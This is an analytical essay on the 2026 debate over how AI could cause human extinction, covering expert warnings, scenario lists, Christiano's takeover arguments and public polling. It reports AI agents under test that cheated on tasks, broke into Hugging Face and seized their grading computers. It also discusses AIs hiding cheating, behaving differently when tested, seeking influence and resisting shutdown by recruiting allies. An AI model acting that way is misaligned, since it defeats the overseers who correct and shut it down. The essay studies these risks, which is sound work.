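Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that current models could at worst break into systems and damage infrastructure. Both men were talking about an AI that does not exist yet, which made it hard for them to say what it would do.

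Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier warnings from inside the industry. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, though both had made similar complaints. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since by then most Americans had turned against new data centres. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

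Another reason bears directly on the value of concrete stories. Over the summer, the break-ins by OpenAI's escaped agents had included one at Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. Coxon did not have to invent the first part of a scenario, because newspapers had already reported something like it, but he lacked the rest.

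### What people wanted him to explain

Forlini complained that the post was vague, offered no proof and gave the public and regulators nothing easy to act on. She wanted to know which projects someone could shut down, which warnings managers had ignored and what laws Coxon would propose. Two other journalists she quotes, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, objected that he had revealed no particular wrongdoing by either company. These are not quite requests for an extinction scenario, although Coxon's critics often treated the two as the same. A detailed story about how an AI could kill eight billion people with an engineered disease would not have told Forlini which managers were negligent, as a leaked email about a skipped safety test might.

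Forlini thought that a more specific post might already have produced change. Politicians had reacted quickly even to the vague one. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI soon agreed that the industry should slow down. But President Trump rejected a ban, and by late September little action had followed. Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to a directive partly because it was narrow enough for officials to answer, and Coxon had not given officials anything that narrow to work with.

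People had asked for a mechanism before, but many more asked in 2026. In 2023 hundreds of AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* called the statement foreboding but vague because it gave no details of how extinction would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described two broad paths, people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It also listed what present systems would have to get much better at before people could lose control of them, including long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. This list is more useful than the two paths because an AI would need most of these abilities whichever weapon it chose, and researchers can already test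 for several of them.

Coxon acknowledged that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and said that "unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *How AI could put humanity at risk*. The reception of Sable and *AI 2027* suggests that this is difficult because readers can end up arguing about any step that a writer spells out.

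The Associated Press then described four scenarios: a nuclear war, an engineered disease, a runaway AI, and a takeover of the internet. Only the runaway AI is what Hubinger had said he feared. For the nuclear war, the report cites RAND's finding that safeguards "at present" prevent an AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if armed forces let AI into the chain of decisions. In the disease scenario, also taken from RAND, humans plan and carry out the attack. The internet scenario comes from a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage, which the report acknowledges might not end humanity. The report explains the runaway AI least, with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an AI that is told to make paper clips and eventually turns the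 whole Earth into factories for them. A reader could finish the article with a fair idea of several AI dangers and still not know why Hubinger gave a figure above 10%.

### Soares against Khlaaf and Xing

CNN spoke to people on both sides for a report that Scripps News also carried. In it, Nate Soares says the worry is an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes ours. He argues that if escaped AIs did not care about people and had any goal that more computers would serve, they would by default make the world uninhabitable for humans, so the exact means does not matter.

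Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, replied that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious ones. Her objection is broader than the one Barnett and colleagues made to the book, which concerned how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from present AIs. She has a point about the form of the claim that "a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone". Showing that one particular way would fail doesn't refute it, and nobody can check every way. Vermeer's team at RAND had tried to disprove the opposite claim, that no way exists, which is much easier to refute because one workable plan would be enough.

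But a claim of this form can still be a good guide to action. "This program contains a bug that nobody has found" is just as hard to refute, and engineers are right to assume it of most large programs because they have long experience of such bugs. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so Soares would need other support. The best candidates are the premises that people can test: whether training gives AIs unintended goals, whether they hide abilities, and whether safety methods that worked on one model keep working on the next. Someone given only a figure such as 10% cannot tell which results would raise or lower it.

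Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, was happy for people to appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence in casual conversation, but for laws and regulation he wanted a "chain of physical evidence" with measurable consequences. Taken literally, this would rule out acting against anything that has not happened yet, but a milder version is common in engineering. Safety assessors for a new nuclear reactor estimate how often each part fails and combine the results before any accident has happened. Someone could treat an AI scenario the same way, measuring the links that exist today, such as how often people carry out an AI's instructions without checking them, and stating which links are guesses, though the guesses would be the links that matter most to Soares.

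Xing also gave two practical reasons to doubt the disease route. He compared making a pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can bring down the whole thing, and said that if it were easy, drug design would be too. This difficulty lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds more than the chance that at least one of many does. His stronger argument was that chemical attacks are rare, even though knowledge of how to make the weapons is already public, because laws and police control the materials. Anyone who wants such a weapon needs supplies, so this argument doesn't depend on guessing which weapon they prefer. However, Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, had suggested that an AI could trick a researcher into doing the work. Controls meant to catch suspicious buyers would be less effective against an honest researcher with a legitimate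 laboratory.

Soares regards the details as beside the point, but he gave several. He mentioned automated biological laboratories, and he argued that once robots can build power plants and factories that make more robots, people will have passed, without noticing, the point where they can still turn the AI off. CNN's reporters answered that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling humanoid robots. Those delays are a reason to expect that point to come later, but they don't show whether Soares has identified it correctly.

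The layout of CNN's report probably affected readers as much as the arguments did. The report takes plague, robots and nuclear weapons in turn, each under a heading that asks a sceptical question, and follows each with objections from experts or the reporters themselves. It treats the nuclear route the same way, although Soares had disowned it. Khlaaf's objection that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet is a good one, but it answers a claim Soares was not making. This was the firmest objection to any of the three routes, yet CNN presented the nuclear route as the most lethal. The report describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing all human life, which RAND's team had doubted.

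### Toby Walsh's good news

In an article republished by CNA as *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, describes five scenarios. He follows four of them with a sentence that begins "The good news here is". He orders the scenarios roughly from vaguest to most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable. Each piece of good news is true or at least reasonable, but some would hinder an AI much more than others.

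In the first scenario, people cannot know what a superintelligence would do, any more than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh offers the reassurance that superintelligence is perhaps still some distance away. This applies to every route to extinction that needs a superintelligence, but it only suggests a delay and would not prevent any of them. It also becomes less reassuring as time passes, and Walsh partly withdraws it in the next sentence, because AI had just solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics and seemed to be getting close on others.

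The second scenario is Bostrom's paper clips, to which Walsh replies that intelligence is not power. He argues that an AI that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits, protests and people standing in front of bulldozers. His example is the resistance to data centres, and the evidence partly supports him. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would slow this route, and many other routes also need large construction projects, so this is the most valuable of Walsh's four reassurances. But it works only while people notice what is happening, object to it and control the courts. Companies are still building many data centres because enough people want them.

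On engineered disease, the third scenario, Walsh argues that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, while very deadly ones tend to kill their hosts before they can spread. He adds that COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and that even the Black Death, which killed more than a third of Europe's people, would probably be much less deadly today because of better medicine and sanitation. But this trade-off is only a tendency among diseases that evolved naturally, and it has plenty of exceptions, such as smallpox, which was both contagious and deadly. The scenario concerns a designed disease, and in the story of Sable people pass on the infection long before it makes them seriously ill, so the trade-off does not protect them. Walsh also mentions that researchers at Stanford University had just used an AI model to create 16 new viruses. His argument is about whether a single virus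 could kill everybody, and it has little bearing on a disease that kills most people and leaves the rest unable to resist.

The fourth scenario is a nuclear war that AI starts by getting into the command system or by feeding false intelligence to the armed forces. Stockpiles have fallen, but Walsh thinks the remaining weapons could still kill perhaps half of humanity, mostly through famine. On his estimate, some four billion people would survive, so this scenario comes closest to being ruled out as a route to extinction, at least through war alone. RAND's finding supports this. But smaller stockpiles don't make the war less likely, and an AI that already had its own robots and power stations would face a much weaker opponent afterwards.

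Walsh and Khlaaf draw opposite lessons from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Khlaaf says it shows how well isolation works, since the worm could not get in through the internet and had to arrive on a USB drive. Walsh cites it as a sign that isolation can fail, because somebody is thought to have carried the drive in. Isolation turns a technical problem into the problem of finding a person to help, which is one of the four steps RAND thought an AI would have to complete. How reassuring that is depends on how easily an AI could recruit people.

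Walsh offers no good news about the last of his five scenarios, which he thinks may be the most likely. In it, humans destroy themselves, perhaps with AI's help, as job losses, misinformation and artificial companions break society until it can no longer support human life "at any scale". This is arguably the vaguest of the five, because he never explains how a broken society would lose its last few million members, although he presents it as the most precise. Societies have collapsed before without anything like that happening. The scenario may seem more probable because readers can already see it beginning.

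Walsh ends by hoping that people will not be too worried. A reader who remembered only the good news would have four reasons for calm, one about timing, one about friction, and two about whether a particular weapon would kill everyone. That reader would be in much the same position as the owner of the bulletproof vest in Alexander's joke. A more careful reader could conclude from the same article that the friction is worth protecting.

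Other commentators proposed remedies for a narrower danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Hubinger was not really talking about AI in general, but likely about the kind of agent behind the summer's break-ins, which has hacking tools, few restrictions, and permission to run for days without supervision. Newport's "obvious solution" is to stop racing to make such agents more powerful. This would help with break-ins, and because it limits what an AI may do on its own, it would hinder more than one route to catastrophe. But Hubinger had said he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which a company could pursue with closely supervised agents. Newport does not believe that language-model agents can become superintelligent, so his solution is adequate on his own view. A reader who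 shares Hubinger's fear and adopts Newport's remedy would be combining two incompatible views.

### Five categories that leave nothing out

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) had given a quite different answer more than a year earlier in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote explicitly for people who respond to warnings of extinction with "But how?". Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They thought preventing it would require some common knowledge that it is plausible, because even people who privately find such stories sensible may feel strange about being the one to raise them.

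Critch and Tsimerman sort the possibilities into five categories by who, if anyone, intends the killing, regardless of the weapon. Either the event is unintentional, or the intention belongs to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. An intention to kill only some people also counts if almost everyone dies as a result. They call the categories exhaustive, and they assign an event that fits several to the earliest on the list.

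Each category has a story:

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries give drone fleets automatic rules for retaliation, and small border violations escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease as a last resort. |
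| Individuals | A group that wants humanity to die rehearses the attack in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| The AI itself | AIs win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that does not need people, and then kill the survivors. |

The first story directly challenges Walsh's argument about friction. Its robots do not have to get round planning permission, because they are voters, officials and the main customers, and the institutions that might have protected people now serve machines. When the remaining humans protest, they lack the money and votes to be heard. Walsh could reasonably reply that people would never grant robots such rights, but that is a different argument from the one about bulldozers.

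Because the categories are exhaustive, nobody can object that the list leaves out a culprit. Walsh's "top five" gives no such guarantee, and psychologists have run experiments on how people judge lists that leave things out. But the categories are exhaustive by logic, just as every animal is either a horse or not a horse, so their completeness doesn't show how likely any of them is. Each category also contains countless routes. The AI in the fifth story could have used a disease, and the company in the third could have used drones. Readers who found a flaw in one story would be wrong to dismiss the whole category, though some probably would. The scheme also covers only killing. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which they consider less abrupt and so less urgent, and the scheme doesn't cover disempowerment without mass death either.

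Critch and Tsimerman deliberately offered no solutions, although they believed many existed. Preventing omnicide requires somebody to have the power to do so, whether one central authority or many separate ones, and most of the options trade security against liberty. Choosing among them means deciding who should hold that power, a political question they considered beyond the scope of their paper. They added that each category calls for different preventive measures. The omission avoids giving readers a narrow fix that they might mistake for safety, but it also leaves them alarmed and with nothing in particular to do, as Coxon left Forlini.

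A complete list of scenarios may not persuade anyone, either. After Coxon's resignation, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote *They really do think AI might kill everyone* to defend the sincerity of people who fear extinction. He ranked the routes by plausibility, with disease first and nuclear war second, and answered the usual objections. To people who say that a few survivors would always remain, he replied that the right policy is the same whether AI might kill 99% of humanity or all of it. But he admitted that the whole thing seemed "too silly to credit", and that he sides with a strong intuition over a convincing argument when the two conflict. Another scenario would not help much for readers like him, who already have an answer to "how?" and still do not believe it.

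### Whether public concern moved

Pollsters ran many surveys that month, but few repeated a question they had asked before 8 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a survey for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In early June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) had found that 27% of registered voters considered extinction through AI likely. The two results cannot show an increase, because the surveys offered different answers to different groups of people.

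Better comparisons suggest that general attitudes to AI barely moved. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The poll had 1,277 respondents, and two polls of that size could easily differ by three points by chance. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for that question alongside it.

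Over a longer period, concern about extinction has grown among liberal Americans. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026 the share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Coxon alone cannot have caused much of this, since those three years also brought better AI, lost jobs and disputes over data centres.

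The polls show more clearly which danger people had in mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. Hubinger's warning was about autonomous AI, so much of the audience had either not understood him or not accepted what he said. Misuse is easier to picture because everyone knows what a terrorist or a hostile government is, and people who hear a warning without a scenario can imagine whatever they already fear.

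They also had to decide what to do. Opinium found that almost one in four people in Britain had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of these had only cut down. Using a chatbot less may be a sensible protest, but it doesn't protect the user from a superintelligence. It would be useful to know how many of these people felt safer as a result. To detect a false sense of security, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they took such a step or read a list like Walsh's, and compare the fall in their concern with what the step or the reassurance had actually achieved.

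## Paul Christiano: takeover stories that do not depend on one weapon

The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes his statement at the time, in which he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI do what its makers intend. Coxon found it hard to say how an AI would defeat humanity, but Christiano had been describing this in public since at least 2019. His best-known account mentions no decisive weapon, so it is harder to answer with a single fix.

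### "What failure looks like"

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong in March 2019. He expects people to be using AI widely before anything goes badly wrong. He says failure will probably not look like the stereotype of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. He tells the story in two parts.

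The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works very well for goals we can measure quickly. A political campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes, but voters can't run a similar trial to learn which candidate would make society better. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. In Christiano's scenario, AI widens these gaps. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces cut complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, which gives the public what he calls a "false sense of security".

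People correct the measures for a while. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for anyone but an AI to make, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. Countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

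The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training tests a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because it needs a good score to be put into use. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default, since influence is useful for a wide variety of goals. One reason for hope, he says, is that training changes a system gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to pretend. But if influence-seeking systems survive training, any test that rewards systems for seeming nice will favour those that are best at it.

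Such systems would at first be useful and harmless. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, some of them would stop behaving as intended, the disturbance would set off failures in others, and people would no longer be able to recover. A takeover could also happen without violence. Automated forces might ignore an order from military leaders, and the leaders' attempt to respond might fail for the same reason.

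The AIs in this story do not need a special weapon because people have already handed them the police, the armies and much of the economy, as in Alexander's route where the AI waits. Christiano had another reason for leaving the ending open: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Sceptics make the same point when they multiply the probabilities of a story's steps.

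### What the story gains and loses

Christiano described this world more fully in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at a workshop for researchers. In it, AIs design and run factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because people are too slow and understand too little of what is happening. He thought that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He said this was true even in his optimistic futures, where the AIs could take over but do not want to.

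When someone in the audience challenged one of his assumptions, Christiano agreed that people would understand AIs better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each. But he added that one could cut almost everything in the talk and some risk would remain. In the story of Sable, most events have to happen before the next one can, whereas Christiano's items mostly make a bad situation worse. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 5% without any of these items, and each of four items multiplies it by 1.5. The risk is then about 25% with all four items and about 17% with three. A good objection to one item is therefore a reason to worry less, but not to stop worrying.

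One weak point in the story is that it needs many AIs to turn against people at about the same time. Christiano said the striking claim was that misaligned AIs may want to take over, and he expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real. Having laboratories check their DNA orders would hardly affect his story, but a reliable way to train AIs without unwanted goals would remove most of the danger it describes.

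The story is also much less vivid than *AI 2027* or the Sable story. It has no villain and no date on which people die, and *What failure looks like* says that the forces taking control from humans would for a time resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Readers may therefore take it for a familiar complaint about capitalism. *The Day After* could show the destruction of Kansas City, while a film of this story might show an official reading a misleading report. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about unfalsifiable claims partly applies here, because the victims may not notice the catastrophe, although researchers can test whether training produces AIs that seek influence.

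### The Hinton Lectures

By November 2026 Christiano thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with this claim and called it his most important sentence. By a takeover he means that AIs pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would call it a takeover even if nobody did. This definition is close to disempowerment and does not specify how the AIs would win.

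In the second lecture, he named several advantages that AIs might have over people, in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that he considers present systems already adept at complex cyberattacks. He also said that in four years there could be billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything. The list resembles the channels of attack that Carl Shulman described in 2023, and the advantages can support one another. For example, an AI can persuade people to build its robots and pay them with money it gets by hacking. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks an AI might take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human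 allies, with the effect snowballing until it has displaced humanity.

Christiano thinks switching off an AI would be harder than it sounds, mainly because people would have to agree to do it. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he argued that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic action to regain control, the AI could spread confusion, so that ordinary people would not know whether the problem came from the AI or from a government or company abusing AI. Anyone who gave up AI would also fall behind rivals who kept it.

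This argument is persuasive because it relies only on ordinary political disagreement, which an AI would merely have to encourage. It applies best to an AI that many people already depend on. If a dangerous model exists only inside one company, the company can switch it off without asking the public, provided somebody notices the danger. Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to detect it.

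Christiano also now takes fast progress very seriously in the lectures, because AI may soon automate AI research, and this makes them easier to attack than the 2019 story. He wrote in 2019 that if progress was fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype, with the same problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the week after the lectures, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Nobody would yet have given such a system control of an army or an economy, so it would have to gain that control through hacking, persuasion or new weapons. Kaveh's questions about supply chains and visible preparations are therefore quite important for the fast story, though they hardly matter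 to the slow one.

### The probabilities and their conditions

Christiano said that he had no quantitative model of a takeover and no similar past events to count, so any number is a subjective opinion. His estimates also depend heavily on what people do. The September estimates below come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The interview estimates come from Patel's summary and Mowshowitz's quotations of Christiano.

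| Occasion in 2026 | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control: 4% within a year, 15% within three years | None reported |
| First lecture | Takeover: "something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| First lecture | Takeover: "exceptionally high" risk, with no number | Realistic policy responses |
| Interview | Loss of control within a year: more like 10% than 1% | None stated |
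| Interview | Loss of control within a year: significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| Interview | Superintelligence within a year: about one in three | No slowdown |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control during a rapid leap to superintelligence. If "quite likely" means more than half the time, a one-in-three chance of that leap implies a risk of losing control of more than 17% within the year.

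His one-year estimate more than doubled between September and November, and the reasons he gave were about the speed of AI progress, not how an AI would attack. According to Infobae, he said that AI had advanced more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, where the share of AI work that was acceptable had risen from less than 2% to about 40% in a year. He had raised the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, but warned that the data deserved little confidence.

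Journalists sometimes left out the conditions on Christiano's estimate. El Diario de Sonora applied the coin flip to the next few years, whereas Infobae explained that it assumed the fastest possible development and that Christiano hoped the real probability was much lower. Someone who hears only "a coin flip" could decide that nothing will help, which would be a serious misunderstanding because Christiano was arguing that the risk depends a great deal on how fast companies develop AI.

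### What Christiano asks for

Christiano wants companies to slow down now, before anyone can be sure it is necessary, because they might not be able to later. Gibbs reports that he said in the third lecture, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He explained that he meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while better safeguards are developed, rather than giving up AI. He was blunter about the companies' work on improved algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

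In the interview with Patel, Christiano asked for this pause to last until the companies can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. If a company stopped because its model had become dangerous and someone then stole the model, the company would be in a close race with a rival that might be less careful, and it would struggle to keep its own work paused. In a similar case that Gibbs reports, the United States decides that further development is unsafe only after the technology has reached an adversary. Christiano thinks this is among the most likely ways to reach an extremely bad situation.

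None of these requests targets a particular weapon. Slowing the development of more capable AI would hinder every takeover route that depends on it. Better security against theft is useful mainly for gaining time, since it makes a pause possible but does not change an AI's goals. The third lecture also covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had joined two months earlier.

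### A real event as a partial rehearsal

Christiano could cite a real incident in his lectures, an advantage his 2019 story lacked. In an incident that OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026, AI agents under test cheated on their tasks, broke into the company Hugging Face to learn more about how they were being graded, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation.

Christiano thinks this incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. Training gives models a high reward for good results, so they learn to cheat when cheating works. If people penalise the cheating they catch, models may learn to hide it. An AI that controls the grading no longer has to avoid detection or penalties. Christiano says the agents did not escalate to seeing humans as obstacles to overcome or aiming to take over completely. If AI systems in 2028 failed in the same way, he suggests, they might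 come to see people as their biggest obstacle and prefer them to be distracted, or prefer that fewer of them were paying attention.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano had already described a range of ways an AI could corrupt the measurement of its own work, from flattering its raters, to falsifying records and taking over a server, to disempowering humanity so that nobody can ever correct the score. The agents in the incident got roughly to the middle of that range. But he had also thought it fairly likely that nobody would see AIs move along it step by step, because a half-measure that people catch is a mistake from the AI's point of view. In Toronto he admitted that a year earlier he would have agreed that such an incident sounded like wild science fiction.

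Sceptics doubt the two escalations that were missing from the incident. Mowshowitz, commenting on the Patel interview, said a key crux was whether such an incident could snowball and be hard to recover from. He believes it could, but doubted that many people agree. He argues that if a task is hard enough, an AI does best by taking over the grading. It might then have to compromise the whole company to avoid being caught, and perhaps go further to protect what it had gained. But he also listed milder endings. The AI might lose interest once it had its reward, or decide that the whole attempt was too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. The agents in the incident were not capable enough to show how often each of these endings would occur.

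### Bad security or bad training

Others took the incident as evidence of poor security that OpenAI should fix. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent years separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. In their account, the agents had learned to cheat in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its products. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

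Good evidence supports the charge of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

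The two writers and Christiano both say that training rewarded cheating and covering it up, but they disagree about whether the problem would remain after OpenAI repaired its test environment. Whether the agents acted of their own volition does not settle this, because a system that takes over computers out of a learned habit has still taken them over. The essay's better argument is that every prominent incident has involved models under test, not released products with reasonable safeguards. That is a good reason for people to stay calm about the chatbots they use, but it is less reassuring about unreleased models inside the companies, which worry Christiano most.

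The writers also want people to examine how catastrophe could actually happen, and expect the necessary measures to be more readily available and less sweeping than the alarm suggests. They argue that human extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if the species survived. This usefully corrects articles that treat a few survivors as good news. However, they focus on misuse and familiar weapons and overlook Christiano's main concern, that people could permanently lose control without any such war.

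People had interpreted the incident differently from the start. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argues that models with such abilities could help security teams find weaknesses first, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the incident proves that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI sells such models and Hugging Face hosts a marketplace for AI developers, so each company's interpretation suited its business. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a cyber operation.

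In *Pick Your Poison*, an August episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that the less reckless OpenAI turned out to have been, the more frightening the incident would be. Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI had been reckless and that the incident was also frightening. He was grateful for the incompetence because it had let the failure appear in an easy, preventable form, but it also gave everyone an excuse to dismiss what had happened. He cared much more that the AIs had tried at all than how far they got.

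### Whether real incidents invite narrow fixes

A real incident can settle some arguments that a story cannot. Nobody can now call it far-fetched that an AI would break into another company to improve its score. But the incident is evidence only for the steps that occurred, and many sceptics doubt the later ones. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who expects AI to start improving itself within a year and expects incidents "way, way crazier" than the one at Hugging Face. Narayanan still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that a market with many competing AIs, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, will stop any one of them from taking control of the future, and a break-in at a single company could not refute such a general argument.

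A real incident may encourage narrow fixes more than fiction does, because investigators look for particular causes and companies then repair them, much as airports did in Schneier's examples. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes stronger network protections, tighter confinement of the programs its agents run, and better monitoring and alerts. These measures would make a similar escape harder regardless of the agents' goals. But the plan also goes beyond narrow fixes. OpenAI will watch the models' reasoning and change how it trains them, which are measures that address the cheating itself and would help against many routes if they worked.

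It is hard to know whether OpenAI's repairs have worked. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that an AI marked down for damaging a server might learn not to do such things, or might learn to make sure that nobody marks it down. He could not say which was more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two are equally likely after the repairs, and that the chance of a year without a serious incident is 95% if the AI has learned to behave and 90% if it has learned to avoid being marked down. A quiet year would then raise the probability that it has learned to behave only from 50% to about 51%. If the public took that year as proof that the repairs had worked, real events would have given it a false sense of security. Christiano raised a related worry in 2019, when he wrote that people who are good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized warnings.

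Mowshowitz's remark suggests that it would be better to count both attempted and successful break-ins by AIs. Stronger security reduces successes even if the agents have not changed, while fewer attempts would be some evidence that training had improved them. But Christiano said in his third lecture that AIs can already tell when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour accordingly, so a fall in attempts would mean little unless the agents believed nobody was watching.

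## Experiments on how stories, lists and partial protection change people's sense of risk

OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face incident, or a story that comes with a plausible remedy, could leave the public calmer than the facts justify. Many psychology experiments bear on whether people react this way. Some suggest that a detailed story makes an event seem more likely than it is. Others suggest that people overlook dangers missing from a list, or relax too much after taking one precaution. Few of these experiments concern AI, and most of those that do measure how much a message alarms people rather than whether it informs them.

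### General arguments about AI

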